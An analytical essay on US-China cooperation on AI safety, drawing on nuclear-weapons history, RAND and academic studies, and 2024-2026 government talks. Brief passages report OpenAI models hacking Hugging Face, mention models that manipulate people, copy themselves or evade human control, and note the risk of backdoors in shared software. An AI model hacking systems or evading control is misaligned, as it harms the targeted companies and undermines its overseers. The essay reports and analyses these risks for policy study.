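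Hecker's history contains a partial fifth case, with Russia as the provider. The Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories broke off relations after the two countries fell out in the late 1950s. They resumed contact in 1992 and still cooperate. Yet the Russian sources mostly describe science relevant to nuclear weapons, with little about safety or security. Ding treats trust as a requirement for sharing complex safety methods, but his argument doesn't imply that scientists who trust each other will choose to work on safety.

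A complex transfer between near strangers would be stronger evidence against the theory. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues guessed that China might already have received help with PALs from Russia. If so, the transfer would have happened within about two years of the laboratories getting back in touch, much less time than the American and Russian scientists took.

The American contacts also taught China things unrelated to safety. Hecker argues that Chinese scientists were less interested in particular weapons secrets than in how American laboratories worked, because "learning the 'how' could last forever". Scientists trained in the West brought back experimental discipline and the habit of checking computer codes against experiments. The China Academy of Engineering Physics reorganized itself along American lines and opened its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students at the end of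 2021. China now has perhaps 600 nuclear weapons, up from a few hundred.

Hecker still thinks cooperation was right. He believes China built its programme mainly through its own efforts, and that the United States lost one of its few views into the programme when it cut contact. He may well be right about both. But Ding says complex safety methods require tacit knowledge, and by Hecker's account, that knowledge was also the most valuable thing China gained from the cooperation.

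### From warheads to AI models

Ding's article discusses the call for a "permissive action link for AI", a safety method that one country could give another to keep powerful systems under human control. His theory implies that governments could share a simple method quickly, as they did with the first PALs, but would need scientists who already know each other to share a complex one. In the interview with Wang, he therefore advised both countries to build channels between scientists now, so that a framework exists if "very transformative AI capabilities" create an opportunity to cooperate.

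Following the advice takes little effort compared with the harm of having no contacts in a crisis. The hard part is getting permission. In the 1990s, Chinese and American weapons scientists had contacts but weren't allowed to use them.

Wang also asked whether the comparison holds, since an AI failure may be much harder to see than a nuclear explosion. Ding gave the example of an autonomous military drone that enters contested waters by accident or because someone has hacked it. Both countries would want ways to verify what had happened, communicate and limit the damage. The danger is realistic, but it is a rather weak argument for sharing technology, because the two militaries would most need an agreed procedure and a staffed hotline, and they could set up both without sharing code.

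The comparison with nuclear weapons is also awkward for Ding because many methods for making AI safer make it more useful, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. Ding acknowledges that the networks through which scientists share safety methods can also leak capabilities. *MAD problem*, an article on possible agreements between the two governments, reports his view that data for monitoring AI safety is hard to distinguish from information important to AI development.

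RAND gives three examples of how this happens. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can teach it to respect freedom or to follow Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also be used to train it to help with them. And research into the inner workings of models has led, in a few cases, to more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of advanced chips. RAND also raises a version of the worry about Pakistan, that a country with more controllable AI may put it into more military systems, including some where it is still not reliable enough.

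RAND recommends discussing subjects such as risk management protocols and incident reporting rather than technical matters. The United States might even learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form. RAND argues that keeping technical secrets could matter even if Chinese researchers will discover most of them anyway, because a lead of a few months could be important if progress speeds up. Ding, who expects technology to spread slowly, would presumably put less weight on those months.

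RAND, like Ding, wants experts to start meeting before they need each other. They differ on whether meetings that avoid technical work would still be useful later. Hecker's experience supports Ding. When Washington limited the 1990s programme to safer subjects, it ended up with the wrong people. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons laboratory, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related matters. Talks about incident reporting could likewise bring together governance specialists who have never trained a large model, while the engineers would still not know each other.

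However, "technical" covers many kinds of work, and some are much riskier to share than others. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare four kinds of research. They ask whether cooperation on each would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

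They consider shared protocols and verification methods the easier areas. Protocols carry little risk of leakage because they mostly write down what both sides already know. For the same reason, they transfer very little knowledge that the other side lacks, which is the kind Ding's theory is about. Protocols can also lead countries to compete over whose national standards prevail.

Joint testing of models and shared infrastructure are harder. Computing power for safety research can also be used to train dangerous systems. A good test may include techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which are useful to anyone. For example, asking models to "think step by step" helped testers find out what the models could do and later became part of how some reasoning models work. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out these areas. Two countries could test models for false or biased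 content without giving away much, but a serious test of cyberattack abilities might require sharing secrets about their own networks.

Verification seems the most promising of the four for Ding's purposes. It means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it, and in many cases this reveals nothing about how to build a better one. Scientists from both countries would still have to solve hard problems together, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988, and both governments would have more reason to believe the results of a method they had helped to design. Bucknall and colleagues warn that an inspector in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security, and that a partner could hide a flaw in the method to cheat later. They suggest developing the method in the open and paying outsiders to look for flaws, which nuclear laboratories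 could not have done with a PAL.

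## What could the two countries discuss, and who should do the talking?

Talks on a topic that is safe to discuss with a rival can still fail if only one side cares about it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for topics that officials and companies in both countries already write about in similar terms. Ding is the last of the eight authors, and Saad Siddiqui and Lujain Ibrahim were the core contributors, so the conclusions are the group's rather than Ding's in particular.

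### Comparing 44 documents

In April 2024 the group collected 30 documents from China and 14 from the United States. They found the government texts through a policy database and a report by Concordia AI, and added company white papers and the technical papers that developers publish with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. They also left out state and provincial rules, but made an exception for two proposed Chinese AI laws, drafted by scholars, that might influence national policy.

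Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read each document line by line and tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance method they addressed. Two authors then separately rated how far the countries overlapped on each topic, and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material showed a shared understanding, "moderate" meant that there were also important differences, and "weak" meant that the differences prevailed. The group did not calculate how often the two raters agreed, so it is hard to tell how much the ratings depend on who made them.

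| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
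| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlaps are on topics that hardly anyone could object to, such as reliability, which the American standards agency NIST defines as the ability to perform as required without failure.

The moderate overlaps matter more, and the differences within them are large. Both countries' documents contain warnings about chemical weapons. But CAICT's safety benchmark puts hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, so it tests whether a model will produce forbidden text. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than what they could already find on the internet. A model that refuses every direct question about poisons might pass the Chinese test but still fail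 the American one if it helps a chemist through a series of innocent-looking steps. The group also found much less Chinese discussion of models that manipulate people, copy themselves or evade human control.

### One topic, from documents to advice

Content provenance means recording where a text, image or video came from, including whether AI made it. American companies had promised the White House to develop labels for AI-generated content. Chinese draft laws and standards called for AI providers to add hidden identifiers to their systems' output and make it traceable. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that governments and companies in both countries were concerned about traceability. They therefore recommended that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body that includes leading American companies, either include Chinese companies in its discussions or set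 up separate discussions with them.

The recommendation is practical because companies could act on it without waiting for diplomats and would reveal little of military value. But part of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because the group also counted a passage in Biden's order about "software bills of materials", which list the components in a piece of software. These lists help buyers learn what a model is made of, but they don't help viewers spot fake videos. The documents also can't show whether the coalition's members want Chinese companies to join, or whether those companies would accept a standard that Americans started.

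The group's other recommendations divide the remaining topics among different kinds of talks. Governments would discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced AI from terrorists and criminals. Documents from both countries show concern about the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and both governments would worry about skilled hackers who work for neither of them. Standards bodies would discuss reliability and adversarial testing, but only for commercial products. Unofficial dialogues would cover newer ideas, such as requiring developers to register any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

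### What agreement on paper leaves out

Of the 189 American passages in the study, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day the group published the first version of its findings, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025). The later paper acknowledges the revocation but argues that some American policies had survived changes of president, including work on global standards and a limited willingness to negotiate with China. That is a reasonable defence of the topics, but the revocation shows how quickly a government can drop a written position.

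Chinese positions also changed. The standards committee TC260 mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, then removed the passage in a later draft. By 2025, its governance framework listed the spread of knowledge about such weapons as a risk. This brought the Chinese text on the topic closer to the American one at about the time Washington withdrew its own.

The group also set aside topics that it considered too sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes. Its list is therefore useful for planning a first meeting, but is a poor test of whether either country would give anything up. Company promises are a poor test too, as the unfulfilled Chinese commitments from the Seoul summit showed. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that documents may not show how governments apply their rules, and that dialogue isn't necessarily most valuable where the countries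 already agree. Two countries that agree that AI should be reliable may gain little from saying so together, and might gain more from arguing about what counts as a proper test for weapons knowledge.

### Airlines, reactors and confidential pressure

In a separate project, Ding studies how international cooperation improved China's handling of other hazardous technologies. The project is motivated by a worry, described in Schmidt Sciences' *Jeffrey Ding 2023 Early Career Fellow*, that autocracies may have a higher risk of accidents because they tend to suppress information and face little public accountability. Chernobyl happened in the Soviet Union, and the Bhopal chemical disaster happened in India when it was much poorer. China is both authoritarian and still developing, so one would expect it to manage these technologies badly.

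Ding told Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, that China has a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power, which he found puzzling. The US Federal Aviation Administration pointed to China as a model when it was trying to help India improve its aviation safety.

In Ding's hypothesis, international industry associations play a large role. A crash frightens people away from flying in general, so every airline has a reason to help or push the weakest performers. Nuclear operators are in a similar position, and they formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators after Chernobyl. In the associations Ding describes, companies privately share safety data and information about incidents, and their peers can put pressure on those that lag. The manager of a badly run plant may share its figures with peers but would hesitate if the public could see them. Ding thinks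 "private naming and shaming" seems to have worked better than public criticism in the industries he has studied.

Aviation safety also depends on people reporting mistakes. American pilots and technicians who do so have legal and professional protection. In China, fear of being punished for reporting was one of the main obstacles to safer flying. According to Ding's early interviews, the solution was to increase the punishment for *not* reporting. He says this made reporting in China equally rigorous.

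However, it is hard to credit the punishments to an industry association, because they require an authority with power over the airlines. This example therefore suggests that the Chinese state was at least partly responsible for the improvement. Chinese airlines also needed permission from foreign regulators to land abroad, which gave them a reason to improve regardless of what their peers thought. Ding presents shared reputation as an initial hypothesis, and he admits that the associations' secrecy makes them hard to research. Outsiders can see that a plant's safety has improved without being able to confirm that shaming its managers in a closed meeting caused the improvement.

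### Do AI companies share a reputation?

The comparison works only if an accident at one AI company damages the others. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked it. The team used an open Chinese model instead, so an American company's failure made a Chinese product look better.

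Competition helps to explain the difference. A nuclear plant in China doesn't compete for customers with one in Georgia, and airlines rarely advertise that their rivals' planes are dangerous. But AI companies compete worldwide, and some advertise safety as an advantage over their rivals. Officials also distinguish between models by nationality. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has described Chinese models used in cyberattacks as dangerous and called America's lead in AI the best defence against them.

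The companies may still share a political reputation, because a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all. That might be one reason OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Security Council for fast, shared incident reporting. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways to verify them and finally a global alert system. But Ding points out that industries have usually adopted new forms of governance in response to severe loss of life. If AI follows that pattern, companies will form an effective association only after the kind of accident it should prevent.

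Confidentiality would also have significant drawbacks for the public. CAICT's largely anonymous ratings already resemble the private comparison Ding describes. If CAICT rated a model high risk, its developer presumably knows, but its users do not. Secrecy is easier to accept in nuclear power because a national regulator can inspect a plant and close it. The United States has no comparable regulator for frontier AI, and China's rules still rely heavily on researchers' ethics. An association could keep minor incidents private while giving regulators its full records and telling the public about serious failures, though each added disclosure would make companies more reluctant to take part.

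An association with members from both countries would face another problem. China's rules on reporting software vulnerabilities are ambiguous, so an American developer that told its Chinese peers about a flaw could not be sure the information would stay among companies.

### What the governments have actually discussed

Official talks have mostly involved presidents and senior political appointees.

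| Meeting | Who took part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | American technical experts; Chinese political and foreign policy officials | Discussion drifted into politics and trade |
| Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 | The two presidents | Both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Agreement to hold a dialogue on AI between the governments |
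| New York, September 2026 | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng | First session; American proposal for incident notifications |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | Written agreement on a continuing dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in major military actions, as Bessent described it |

In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the failure in Geneva on mismatched delegations. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American experts. MacCarthy and Schonander want each country to send senior officials together with specialists from the relevant agencies. When they wrote in July 2026, there were rumours that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders.

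In September Bessent met He Lifeng instead. Their ranks matched better, but both men mainly handle economic policy, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI exchange as part of trade consultations. MacCarthy and Schonander had wanted to keep chip controls out of the AI talks entirely. According to Roytburg, loosening those controls was one of Xi's main requests that week, so officials probably had chips in mind when they discussed AI at the same set of meetings.

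In their Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander propose topics close to those in the 2025 study: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each country explains how it deals with a risk and neither makes its own precautions conditional on the other's. They offer the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model. The governments negotiated when and where to announce it, but each had its own reasons to keep humans in control. This approach avoids hard questions about verification. But it gets each government to do only what it already wanted to do, so it could not get either side to slow down if that side feared losing the race.

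After the Beijing summit, Bessent promised a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. This closely matches a topic that Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended to governments, though their study may not have influenced anyone, since governments have wanted to keep weapons from terrorists for decades. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of talks to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos that April, but Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead.

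The clearest written result came in September. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. They provide for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". Three days before the White House announcement, Trump told the UN that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

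In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought a crisis-management mechanism proposed by the analyst Paul Triolo was too much to hope for in the next phase. The governments have now agreed on part of one, the incident channel, though without the red lines Triolo wanted. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

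In Ding's aviation research, people reported mistakes when they were protected for speaking up or penalized for staying silent. The two governments have announced no such protections or penalties for this channel. A government that reports a runaway model reveals a weakness to its main rival, and it may not know about the incident unless one of its own companies reports it.

In a November speech, Bessent was still saying that the two countries were setting up the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). It is unclear whether the officials held another round of the dialogue that month.

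Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, a topic outside the categories of the 2025 study. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Reuters quotes Bessent referring both to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions". A single drone straying into contested waters, the accident Ding described to Wang, might not count as a major action.
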